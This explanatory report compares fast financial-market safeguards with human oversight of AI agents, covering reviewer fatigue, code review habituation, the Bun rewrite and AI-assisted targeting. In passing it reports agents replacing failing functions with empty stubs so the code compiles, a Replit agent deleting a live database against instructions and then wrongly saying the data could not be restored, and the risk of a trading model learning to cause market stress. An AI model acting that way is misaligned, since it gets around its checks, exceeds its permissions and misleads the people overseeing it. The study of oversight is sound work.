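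Citigroup's software blocked $255 billion of the basket. For the rest, it showed a pop-up listing 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible. The trader dismissed the whole list without scrolling down, which the software allowed. The remaining $189 billion then went to a trading program, which had sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe by the time the trader noticed the error and cancelled the order. Share prices fell sharply in several countries, especially in the Nordic region, before recovering.

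At ten words each, the 711 warnings would have taken half an hour to read, which was too long to be useful. The important sign of a problem was the number of warnings, since no ordinary order produces 711, but the pop-up did not emphasize it. One line saying that the order was several thousand times larger than intended would have taken a few seconds to read.

The bank's separate monitoring team also had alerts about the order, but the regulators found that it took too long to escalate them. The damage was limited mostly because the program was designed to spread the sale over the rest of the day, so it had sold less than 1 percent of the $189 billion when the trader stopped it. If it had followed trading volume with no regard to price, like the mutual fund company's program in 2010, the losses in the same few minutes could have been much larger.

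### Crashes that last less than a second

In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), the physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues searched US share prices from January 2006 to February 2011 for crashes and spikes too fast for people to react to. They counted a fall as a crash if the share's price ticked down at least ten times in a row and lost more than 0.8 percent within 1.5 seconds, and counted an equivalent rise as a spike. They found 18,520 crashes and spikes.

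Johnson and colleagues then compared the sizes of events of different durations. Among events longer than about a second, sizes roughly followed a power law, a common pattern in financial markets in which very large moves are rare, but less rare than a bell curve would suggest. The pattern broke down among shorter events. The paper cites evidence that even a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that the king is in checkmate. Johnson and colleagues concluded that the market behaves differently below roughly this time scale because only machines can take part. In their model, many programs with little time to process information have only a few simple strategies available, so large groups of them buy or sell together and the price jumps.

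The count averages only about 15 events per trading day across thousands of shares. The explanation is also open to doubt. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012), by Anton Golub, John Keane and Ser-Huang Poon, attributes most such events to intermarket sweep orders. These let a trader fill a large order at one exchange, at worse and worse prices, without that exchange first checking for better prices elsewhere. A person could send one such order and push a share through ten prices in a few milliseconds, which would look on a chart like many programs competing.

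Whichever explanation is right, nobody can stop a crash that lasts half a second, because people need about a quarter of a second just to react to a signal they are expecting. But a price that falls and recovers within a second affects only the trades made during that second, which an exchange can cancel later, whereas Knight's fault ran for about 45 minutes.

### Do language models trade this fast?

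Language models mostly do not react as fast as high-frequency trading programs, which respond in thousandths or even millionths of a second. At its Standard speed of 54 tokens per second, GPT-5.6 Sol takes about 19 milliseconds to write a single token and more than seven seconds to write 400 tokens of reasoning. The five-second trading pause during the 2010 flash crash would have started and ended while the model was still reasoning about the fall in price. On the Ultrafast service, the same reasoning would take about half a second. The small Llama model on Taalas hardware could write 400 tokens in 24 milliseconds, which approaches the speed of trading programs, but it is a much weaker model.

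Researchers have built many trading agents on language models. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 185 studies up to September 2026. In 80 of them, an agent chose trades and researchers tested the results in a simulation, a benchmark, a live market or a backtest, which replays past prices. The survey lists latency, the delay before an agent acts, as one of the field's main bottlenecks. A simple backtest can hide this problem because the replayed prices don't change while the model is thinking. Only 47 of the 80 studies were explicit about how an agent's orders turned into trades.

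In October 2025, the research company Nof1 gave six leading language models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrency derivatives by themselves for about two weeks, in a contest called Alpha Arena. Its software prompted each model for a decision every few minutes, which was slow enough for a person to follow every trade, though perhaps not around the clock for two weeks. Four of the six models lost money, and GPT-5 lost more than half of its stake.

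Regulators worry more about what such agents might do together. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the British financial system, warned that firms relying on similar AI models might all take the same positions and then sell at the same time. It also warned that an autonomous trading model could learn that it profits from market stress and try to cause it. Both warnings were about possible future behaviour, not a crash that AI agents had already caused. Neither danger requires millisecond trading, since the selling in 2010 built up over 13 minutes.

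Language models are slower than trading programs but already fast compared with a human overseer. The agent from the earlier examples reasons for 400 tokens before each action and then takes a second to carry it out. In the 45 minutes that Knight needed to stop its orders, the agent would complete about 320 actions at standard speed and about 1,760 on the Ultrafast service.

Even an agent that trades slowly can start or change a program that trades quickly. In 2010, a person had to enter only a few settings before the mutual fund company's program began to sell. Xia and colleagues describe agents that search for new trading rules, and some that change their own strategy code in response to results. Knight's staff spread their update over several days and still missed one of eight servers. If an agent rewrote its strategy after every hour of poor results, its overseers could miss the same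 kind of mistake several times a day.

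## Which market safeguards work at machine speed?

The market safeguards that act fast enough all carry out a decision someone made in advance, such as the price at which trading stops or the largest order a broker's software will pass on. They act in seconds or less, and nobody has to understand the problem first. Some also give people time to think, but others last less than a thousandth of a second and help only computers.

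### Halting the whole market

US exchanges adopted their first market-wide circuit breakers in 1988, a year after the Dow Jones index fell 22.6 percent in one day. The aim was to give traders an "enhanced opportunity to assess information" during extreme moves, as quoted in IEX's *price discovery during market wide circuit breakers part 1*. Under the current rule, trading in all US stocks and stock options stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and for another 15 if the loss reaches 13 percent. At 20 percent, trading stops for the rest of the day. Software checks the index every second and sends the halt message to the exchanges.

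The rule stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. These figures come from the MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges wrote with advisers from large financial firms:

| Date | Halt began | Day's lowest point | Day's close |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
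| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

All of the more than 9,000 stocks stopped trading promptly. Stock index futures took longer because the futures exchange, CME, did not receive the automatic message. Its staff were on a conference call that had opened before each halt, and they stopped trading by hand when they heard the announcement. Although they were expecting the signal and knew how to respond, they took about a minute each time, and about 4,400 contracts changed hands in the meantime.

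During a halt, traders can read the news, cancel old orders and enter new ones. Each stock then reopens with an auction that matches the collected orders at a single price. The working group concluded that the halts calmed the market without causing harm, but the exchanges were judging their own rule. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports more mixed results. Right after trading resumed, prices swung more and the gap between buying and selling prices widened. But trading volume rose, and so did purchases of the stocks that had fallen most, so the pauses seem to have brought buyers back. This evidence is limited because all four halts came within ten days during the same crisis, so they are closer to one test than four independent ones.

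South Korea has used its own rule far more often. On 6 November 2026 its main share index, the KOSPI, fell more than 8 percent within minutes of opening, and trading stopped for 20 minutes. This was the tenth circuit breaker of the year, according to The Korea Herald's *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). The country also has a milder measure called a sidecar, which suspends only program trading, the orders that computers send for whole baskets of shares. The Korea Times' *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) describes one on 23 November that lasted five minutes. A sell-side sidecar requires index futures to be down at least 5 percent for at least a minute.

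A sidecar slows automated trading while letting people keep trading, which is close to what an overseer of AI agents might want, but it does not always stop a fall. Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026) reports that sidecars took effect early one morning in July, yet the KOSPI index still went on to lose 8 percent and triggered the full circuit breaker.

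### Price bands for single stocks

Since the 2010 crash, US exchanges have also limited how far a single share's price can move, under a system called limit up-limit down (LULD). The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) explains that the system averages a share's price over the previous five minutes and blocks trades too far above or below that average. For most large companies the limit is 5 percent, so a share that has averaged $25 can trade only between $23.75 and $26.25. If the best offer to sell drops to the lower limit, or the best offer to buy rises to the upper one, traders have 15 seconds to accept or cancel those orders. Otherwise, trading in the share pauses for five minutes, and the exchange can extend the pause by another five, according to the LULD Plan's website.

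In 2025 the 15-second countdown started 97,195 times, or about 389 times per trading day, and there were 10,763 pauses, about 11 for every 100 countdowns. So 15 seconds were usually enough to avoid a pause. Trading programs were presumably mainly responsible, since a human driver needs about 15 seconds just to regain an overview of the traffic.

In a letter about the LULD Plan, the exchanges say they believe the bands have reduced the harm from sudden price moves. The number of pauses can't confirm this, because it doesn't show what prices would have done without the bands. But the bands do prevent trades at a penny like those in 2010, at least between 9:30 a.m. and 4 p.m.

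Market safeguards will be weaker at night. Nasdaq and NYSE Arca are due to begin trading 23 hours a day on 6 December 2026, according to *Nasdaq and NYSE Arca Are Set to Launch 23-Hour Stock Trading* (Ehsan, 2026). For trading between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m., the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) allows most shares to move up to 20 percent from the evening's prices and provides for no automatic pauses. The market will depend most on human judgment when the fewest people are awake. Exchange staff can halt a share if they see a reason to, and it then stays halted for the rest of the night session.

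Prices can also trigger false alarms. In July, on a Korean trading platform called Nextrade, a trade of a single share in the chipmaker SK hynix pushed the price down by the 30 percent daily limit before the main market opened. Long reports in *SK海力士盘前一度跌停30%，Nextrade宣布将引入波动熔断机制* that an offshore cryptocurrency exchange used that price to value its own contracts, which led to forced sales of about 83 billion won. Nextrade's limit stopped the share from falling further, but the false price still spread to the other exchange. After a second incident, Nextrade announced that any order priced more than 10 percent from the last close would start a two-minute auction instead of trading immediately.

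### Does an approaching limit speed up selling?

Traders who expect a halt may hurry to sell before they are stuck with their shares, and their selling brings the halt closer. Economists call this the magnet effect. As MIT Sloan explains, *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) compares a mathematical model of a market with and without a circuit breaker. With one in place, prices became far more volatile near the limit, trading surged and a halt became more likely. Their analysis of market data supported these predictions.

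In the best-known real case, a Chinese rule that took effect in January 2016 stopped trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, fell 5 percent, and closed the market for the day if it fell 7 percent. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index hit both limits. On 7 January it hit both again, and the market closed less than half an hour after opening, with trading halted for 15 of those minutes. Regulators suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days.

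*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to steady the market, delayed price adjustment to new information and increased volatility. *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* finds that falls in Chinese index futures were more likely when a halt was imminent. One safeguard may also have strengthened the side effects of another. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) looks at a small group of shares that rose to their own daily price ceilings while the market collapsed. By one measure, the pull of those ceilings on share prices grew six-fold as the index came within 3 percent of a market-wide halt.

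China's limits were probably too close together. Anyone who still wanted to sell after the 5 percent halt had good reason to sell as soon as trading resumed, because a further fall of 2 percentage points would close the market. Something similar happened in the United States on 27 October 1997, the only time before 2020 that its circuit breakers stopped trading. The Dow fell 4.5 percent and trading stopped for half an hour. Twenty-four minutes after it resumed, the index reached the second limit, at about 7 percent, which closed the market for the day. The MWCB Working Group reports a widespread view that having the limits so close together may have added to the selling. The first two US limits are now 6 percentage points apart, and only a 20 percent fall ends the day's trading.

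The evidence from March 2020 on the magnet effect is mixed. The working group found no such effect, reasoning that the index kept falling after the halts at 7 percent but never reached 13 percent. This argument is weak because the magnet effect concerns what happens before a halt, and on 16 March the halt came one second after the market opened. WFE, an association of exchanges, examined the moments before the halts and found that traders held back from aggressive trading. But the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that the falls seemed to accelerate towards the limit.

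The effect therefore seems to depend on how regulators design the rule. They could space the limits further apart or change what triggers a halt. In the model from *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a halt does less harm before it happens if it is triggered by how strongly prices fluctuate rather than by a particular price.

### Limits on orders and kill switches

Circuit breakers respond to prices that have already moved, whereas pre-trade limits stop a bad order before it reaches the exchange. The SEC's Market Access Rule, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers that send orders to an exchange to automatically reject any that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, or whose price or size looks like a mistake. These checks can take millionths of a second, so they can keep up with trading programs.

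The rule was already in force in 2012, when Knight Capital had a $2 million limit that could not block any orders. Knight became the first firm the SEC penalised under the rule. In 2022, Citigroup's software blocked more than half of the mistaken basket, but the trader could dismiss the warnings about the rest. A limit that a hurried person can dismiss still depends on that person's judgment. The harm that stricter limits prevent is hard to measure because firms have little reason to publicise the orders they blocked.

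A kill switch is for problems that the limits miss. Since January 2018, EU rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to be able to immediately cancel all their unexecuted orders at every trading venue. Trading venues must have a similar function for their members' orders. Firms must also monitor their trading in real time, with alerts that arrive within five seconds.

The alerts help people notice a problem and the kill switch helps them stop it, but someone still has to decide to use the switch, and that decision held up Knight's staff. A kill switch also can't undo trades, so a firm that presses it after buying $1 billion of unwanted shares still owns them. If the firm has made only the first of two trades meant to offset each other's risk, the switch may also prevent it from making the second.

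### Delays that only computers notice

IEX, a US stock exchange, delays every incoming order by 350 microseconds, or millionths of a second, by sending it through about 38 miles of coiled fibre-optic cable. An average adult takes about 660 times as long to click a mouse after a light appears. The delay, known as a speed bump, gives IEX's computers time to detect price changes at other exchanges. Suppose an investor's order to buy follows the best price elsewhere, and that price drops from $10.00 to $9.99. IEX can lower the order to $9.99 before a fast trader can sell to the investor at $10.00.

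When IEX applied to become a full exchange, competitors and trading firms objected that its displayed prices might be out of date by the time an order arrived. The SEC approved the application in June 2016, treating the delay as too short to matter.

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposed a bigger change. It compared a futures contract and a fund that both follow the S&P 500, so their prices should move together. When one moved first, a fast trader could buy the cheaper one and sell the other at a profit. As traders competed to be faster, the median duration of these opportunities fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011, but the typical profit from each hardly changed, so the race remained worthwhile.

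A frequent batch auction ends the race for speed among trading firms. The exchange collects orders for a short time, such as a tenth of a second, and then matches them all at one price. In an ordinary market, the exchange processes messages in order of arrival. Suppose a market maker offers 100 shares at $10.01 when news makes them worth $10.10. The market maker tries to cancel, and ten fast traders try to buy. If all eleven are equally fast, the market maker is too late ten times out of eleven and loses $9 each time. To cover such losses, market makers offer everyone worse prices, and every firm has a reason to pay for equipment that saves another microsecond.

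With an auction every 100 milliseconds, the market maker usually has plenty of time to cancel. If the traders react in 0.1 milliseconds and the market maker in 0.2, the difference matters only when the news arrives between 0.1 and 0.2 milliseconds before the auction, about one time in a thousand. Even then, arriving first no longer helps, because the ten traders have to outbid one another for the same 100 shares, which pushes the price to nearly $10.10. The market maker loses almost nothing, and a faster connection is worth very little.

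Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, measured races to trade or cancel orders using 43 days of London Stock Exchange messages from 2015. Ordinary market data show only who won, but these messages also include the failed attempts. Among the 100 largest companies, each stock had about one race a minute, and races made up about a fifth of trading volume. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 microseconds, so at least 23,000 of that length would fit into one human reaction time. Six firms accounted for more than 80 percent of the wins and losses.

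The average race was worth only about half of the smallest possible price change, but the researchers estimate that races are worth about $5 billion a year in total across stock markets worldwide, a figure they extrapolated from one exchange. They also estimate that eliminating the races would reduce investors' cost of trading by 17 percent.

Critics reply that delays can make trading more expensive. A market maker who has to wait for the next auction doesn't know whether an order will trade, so they can't immediately offset the risk elsewhere and may ask for a better price in return. A delay on one exchange can also harm the others. In 2015 the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha introduced a delay of 1 to 3 milliseconds but exempted certain market-maker orders. *The Value of a Millisecond* (2017), by Haoming Chen, Sean Foley and colleagues, found that trading costs rose across the whole market.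 Taiwan's stock exchange switched from auctions every five seconds to continuous trading in March 2020.

Neither case is strong evidence for or against the proposal. TSX Alpha's delay gave some traders an advantage over others, which a batch auction is meant to prevent, and Taiwan held an auction every five seconds, while the proposal is for one every tenth of a second. Even if the proposed auctions worked as intended, they would be too quick for anyone to intervene.

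### What carries over to AI agents

Pre-trade limits are the easiest of these safeguards to transfer, because a company can apply them to its own agents without anyone else's cooperation. Software can check each command before it runs, just as a broker's software checks each order. But commands are harder to judge than orders. An order has a price and a size, so its possible cost is easy to estimate, while one command may delete a temporary file and an almost identical one may delete a customer database. Limiting what the agent can reach is often simpler than judging each command.

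Circuit breakers must track a number, and AI agents have no equivalent of a share price. Operators can still count some kinds of harm. One agent allegedly deleted 48,000 files, and a limit of 1,000 deletions would have stopped it after about two seconds. But the agent that deleted PocketOS's database did so with a single command, and an agent that writes subtly faulty code for a week may never exceed any limit.

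Pausing everyone at once is harder still. US stock exchanges follow a common rule, yet index futures kept trading for a minute after each halt in March 2020. The false SK hynix price caused losses on an exchange that Korean rules don't cover. AI agents run on the computers of many companies, which have no common rule or central venue. A model provider could pause every agent that depends on its servers, but not agents that use another provider's model or one their operators have downloaded. A sidecar for AI agents would also have to distinguish their actions from people's, which websites often can't do.

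A pause also achieves more in a market than it does for an AI agent. While trading is stopped, thousands of people with money at stake try to work out the right price, and the reopening auction combines their answers. When an AI agent pauses at 3 a.m., nobody will look into the problem unless the operator has arranged for someone to be on call.

Exchanges can also repair some of the damage from a late halt. US options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades reported after the March 2020 halts had begun. The operator of an AI agent may be able to restore a file from a backup, but can't take back an email that a customer has already read.

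Agents might show a version of the magnet effect. An agent that tracks its budget could rush through the remaining steps and skip its usual checks when the budget is nearly used up. This is speculation, but China's experience is a good reason to leave plenty of room between the limit that pauses an agent and the limit that ends its task.

Batching could help where agents compete to be first. If a website sells concert tickets to whoever clicks first, buyers have a reason to let their agents act without asking. If the site instead collects requests for an hour and then draws lots, buyers can check what their agents are about to buy without hurting their chances. A coding agent is different, because its owner benefits from faster work even without competitors.

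## How well do people oversee fast AI systems today?

In a 2026 test, 1,053 people reviewed a coding agent's commands. Each was shown one clearly dangerous command, and 86 percent approved it. Experienced users tend to let the agent run without approvals and interrupt it when they see a problem. On very large jobs, a person can do little more than check the process that produces the work.

### Approving one command at a time

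Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked users for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of these requests. This doesn't prove that they are careless, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99 percent if one command in a hundred were dangerous. Users push back more on the agent's plans, rejecting 39 percent of those it presents, though many of these rejections probably reflect a preference for a different approach rather than a safety concern.

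Anthropic hired professional testers through a research vendor to find out whether people notice dangerous commands, and didn't tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one request with a dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 of the 1,053 testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands, so the text contained enough information to identify most of them as dangerous.

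Fatigue can explain only part of this result, because about five in six testers approved the command even early on. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, and the owner of a real database would probably check more carefully. Anthropic published the figures when it made an automated check the default in place of manual approval, so it had a reason to make manual approval look bad. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, unless the testers who got through 50 requests were hastier from the start.

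Careful approval takes more time than most users have. Anthropic says approval requests add up to dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. Making 200 decisions would take 6 hours and 40 minutes at two minutes each, compared with about 17 minutes at five seconds each.

Dangerous commands can also look reasonable. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project). The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server. Another user told an agent to cancel "my job", and it tried to delete the job with the most similar name. To refuse these commands, a reviewer would have to know what the user meant by "old branches", or who owned the job.

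By mid-2026, 62 percent of users had at some point switched off permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for the commands that can do the most damage, and 25 percent of interactive sessions started with the requests off. Without these requests, users no longer approve commands before they run and can, at best, monitor the system and step in.

### Letting the agent run

People hand over more control to AI agents as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. But experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

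Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users watch the agent and step in when necessary. That is plausible, since someone who approves every step rarely needs to interrupt. However, most interruptions seem to be about the quality of the work. When Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason, the most common reasons were that the user was supplying missing technical context or corrections (32 percent) and that the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17 percent). Stopping a harmful action was not among the top five.

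The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, in which the agent from the earlier examples could take about five actions at standard speed. The 99.9th percentile turn length rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Someone watching a 45-minute turn would pass the half-hour mark, after which Mackworth's participants missed more signals.

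Anthropic looked at 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73 percent of them. People were involved less often in the most complex tasks (67 percent) than in the simplest (87 percent). About 8,000 of the actions, or 0.8 percent, seemed irreversible. These figures are rough, because Claude estimated them from the text of each action, and Anthropic can't see any checks that its customers make later.

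Agents sometimes stop to ask the user a question. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. This helps a slow overseer because the agent waits for the answer. But it depends on the agent recognising that it is unsure, and the agent that deleted PocketOS's database did so without asking.

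### Reviewing finished code

Programmers usually submit changes to shared code as a pull request, which someone else reviews before the changes become part of the main version. The reviewer is under less time pressure than someone approving commands, since the code doesn't take effect until the review is over.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents, a total of 11,429 reviews over seven months. The reviewers approved 27.9 percent of pull requests in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4 percent in the last tenth, while their comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because more work was waiting.

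An obvious explanation is that the agents got better. Yu and colleagues can't rule this out, because they didn't measure the code's quality, but they think habituation fits the data better. They argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would approve more code but still inspect it as closely as before, and so would write as many comments. This argument is weak, because a reviewer who finds fewer faults has less to comment on, however closely they read.

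The pull requests did not get smaller, so later ones were probably not much easier to review. Reviewers also had not become more lenient in general, since approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8 percent in January to 29.1 percent in June. The remaining explanations for the rise in approval of agents' pull requests are better agents, misplaced trust or some of both. The rise was not uniform, as 52 percent of reviewers became more approving and 28 percent became less so.

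Amplifying's *Coding Agents* looked at 230 agent-written pull requests merged into well-used or company-owned projects in May and early June 2026, and found that 44.3 percent had no human reviewer. For OpenAI's Codex, the median time from opening to merging was 11 minutes. A reviewer who reads 400 lines an hour gets through about 73 lines in that time. However, these records don't show whether the person who gave the agent its task read the code beforehand.

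### Does overseeing wear out the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that someone has to judge AI agents' actions as they happen, because agents can act in more ways than anyone can test in advance. That person is usually also the user, who has to check the agent while trying to finish a task. Checking involves long plans, logs and explanations, so users are tempted to take shortcuts. The loss of skills that Bainbridge described then makes the agent's mistakes harder to catch.

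In research on experienced developers, participants assumed that an agent would do what its plan said, and that code which passed its tests was correct. The first assumption matters because users seem to examine plans more closely than individual commands, so they may well approve steps that depart from a plan they checked carefully.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop, though they offer no direct evidence that it has happened. Developers often train and evaluate models on people's approval. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will produce more text of that kind, and the next users will find it even easier to approve without thinking.

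Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions, and that agents are changing faster than people can adapt. They agree that better explanations and logs help, but don't think these will solve the problem, because a tired person still has to read them and a fluent explanation can increase trust in a wrong answer. They also argue that nobody has yet shown that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary, as some expect, and that training on the judgment of worn-out overseers could make alignment worse.

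The evidence is strongest for the short-term part of their argument. Anthropic's testers did worse after many requests, but this doesn't show whether they lost skills over months. The rise in interruptions among experienced users is some evidence against the idea that using agents pushes people out of the loop, at least for programmers who choose to keep using them.

Reid and colleagues describe a related problem, oversight saturation, in which agents produce more work than people can review and approval becomes a reflex. It can go unnoticed for a long time because the records still show normal approvals until something goes wrong.

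They recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and tracking how long requests wait, how long each review takes and how often reviewers overrule the agent. If the workload exceeds the maximum, the organisation has to slow the agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. It can also plant known errors and compare how many of them reviewers catch at their normal workload with how many they catch when they have plenty of time. The difference shows how many more errors reviewers miss because of their workload.

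Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting errors and giving reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or more training. They warn that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could use to judge performance. A reviewer who fears that may learn to spot the tests without getting better at spotting real errors. Still, planted errors are the most direct measure available, since an approval rate of 97 percent could reflect either excellent or terrible oversight.

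### 535,000 lines in 11 days

In May 2026 Jarred Sumner supervised a translation far too large for one person to read. He wanted to move Bun, a program he created to run JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors that had caused crashes. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that Claude translated the 535,496 lines in 11 days.

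At 400 lines an hour, one person would need about 167 eight-hour days to read that much code. At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines per minute, so a person would need more than three hours to read one minute of output. In the busiest hour, the agents saved 695 sets of changes, or about one every five seconds.

Sumner did much of the human work before the agents started. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate each pattern in the old code, then had it write the decisions down as a guide, which he read over. He tried the method on three of the 1,448 files before starting on the rest with 64 instances of Claude.

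For each change, one instance wrote the code and two others looked for faults. The reviewers saw only the change, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. The compiler, which turns source code into a working program and rejects code that breaks the language's rules, then found about 16,000 errors, and the agents worked through them. Finally, they ran Bun's existing tests, which contain about a million checks. The tests were written in TypeScript, so they could check the Rust version against the same standard as the old one.

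Sumner spent most of the 11 days monitoring the agents and reading some of what they produced. When something went wrong, he had Claude change the agents' instructions instead of fixing the code by hand. Once, when he told them to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty ones, which compile but do nothing. Sumner noticed and told the reviewing agents to reject workarounds that needed a long justification, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

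The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that writing the code took only about two days, so most of the remaining time went into making it work. Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. On 14 May the Rust version passed the tests on all six combinations of operating system and chip that Bun supports.

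Claude Code has used the new version of Bun since 17 June, and Sumner says "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) found a version of Bun newer than the latest official release in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports the claim that the new code was in use. But a lack of complaints is weak evidence that the code has no rare faults. Sumner also works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the model that did the translation.

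The job was unusually easy to check because the old program already defined the right behaviour, its tests were thorough, and users ran the old version until the new one was ready. A team building a new product with agents has no old version to compare it with, and if agents also write the tests, the tests may contain the same misunderstandings as the code.

### Damage within minutes

Sumner's agents began to interfere with one another about two minutes after he started them on all the files. They shared a working folder, and one ran a command that set aside all the agents' unsaved changes. Another brought set-aside changes back, and then an agent ran a command that discards all unsaved changes. The damage was small because the run had just begun. Sumner banned these commands and restarted the agents, so he didn't have to catch the next such command in time.

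Agents that work on live systems leave less room for mistakes. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no changes. The agent then wrote that it could not restore the data, but Lemkin tried anyway and the restoration worked. An overseer who relies on the agent's account may therefore give up on a fix that is still available.

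Nobody knows how common such incidents are. Reid and colleagues note that public databases mostly record dramatic failures, and that companies have little reason to report the smaller ones they discover internally. We can tell from the known cases how fast an agent can do damage, but we can't use them to estimate how often people stop one in time.

### Approving targets

The most serious decisions that people approve at a machine's pace are about whom to kill. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries, which track aircraft and missiles by radar and fire interceptors at them, shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. In March, one battery classified a British Tornado jet as a missile heading for the battery's radar, and the Patriot crew shot it down.

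Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the crew had about a minute to decide, and that the army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. A minute is hundreds of times longer than a simple reaction takes, but the crew had little information with which to question the classification, partly because some of their communications equipment had not arrived. A slower response would have been better, because the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

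In April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic, a design suited to heavy missile attacks. In Iraq the batteries mostly detected friendly aircraft, which flew about 41,000 missions. With so many flights to classify, even a very low error rate could lead to a fatal mistake.

In the war on Iran that began in February 2026, US forces used Maven, a Palantir system that uses AI to help identify targets. Newsweek reported in November that Maven had helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or an average of one every 86 seconds. That rate doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target, because many people may have worked in parallel and prepared some of the strikes in advance.

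One strike in that war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to press reports citing US officials, outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI were to blame. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by late November, and Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

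These accounts do not necessarily contradict each other. A person can make the final decision and still rely too heavily on the system, as most of Anthropic's testers did when they approved the dangerous command. If the intelligence was out of date, reacting faster would not have helped. Someone would have had to check it against a newer source.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Providers must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training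 and authority.

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

These rules have been postponed until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and education, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Gardhouse and colleagues note that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. Article 14 will therefore probably not cover an ordinary coding agent. The Act also exempts systems used only for military purposes.

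Article 14 requires oversight to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which people use it, which could be read to include the system's speed. But it sets no minimum time for an overseer's decision, no maximum number of decisions per hour and no deadline for a stop to take effect. The EU's rules for automated trading are more precise, since they require alerts within five seconds. Under Article 14, a company could give a trained reviewer a stop button and five seconds per decision, and a regulator or court would have to decide whether that was effective oversight.

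## Can faster machines do the overseeing?

Software can check an agent's actions about as fast as the agent takes them, and in Anthropic's test it caught far more dangerous commands than people did. With such a monitor, people write the rules in advance and handle the exceptions. But monitors take time too. Checking a simple limit takes millionths of a second, while investigating a whole session takes many minutes, and the fastest monitors can make only the simplest judgments.

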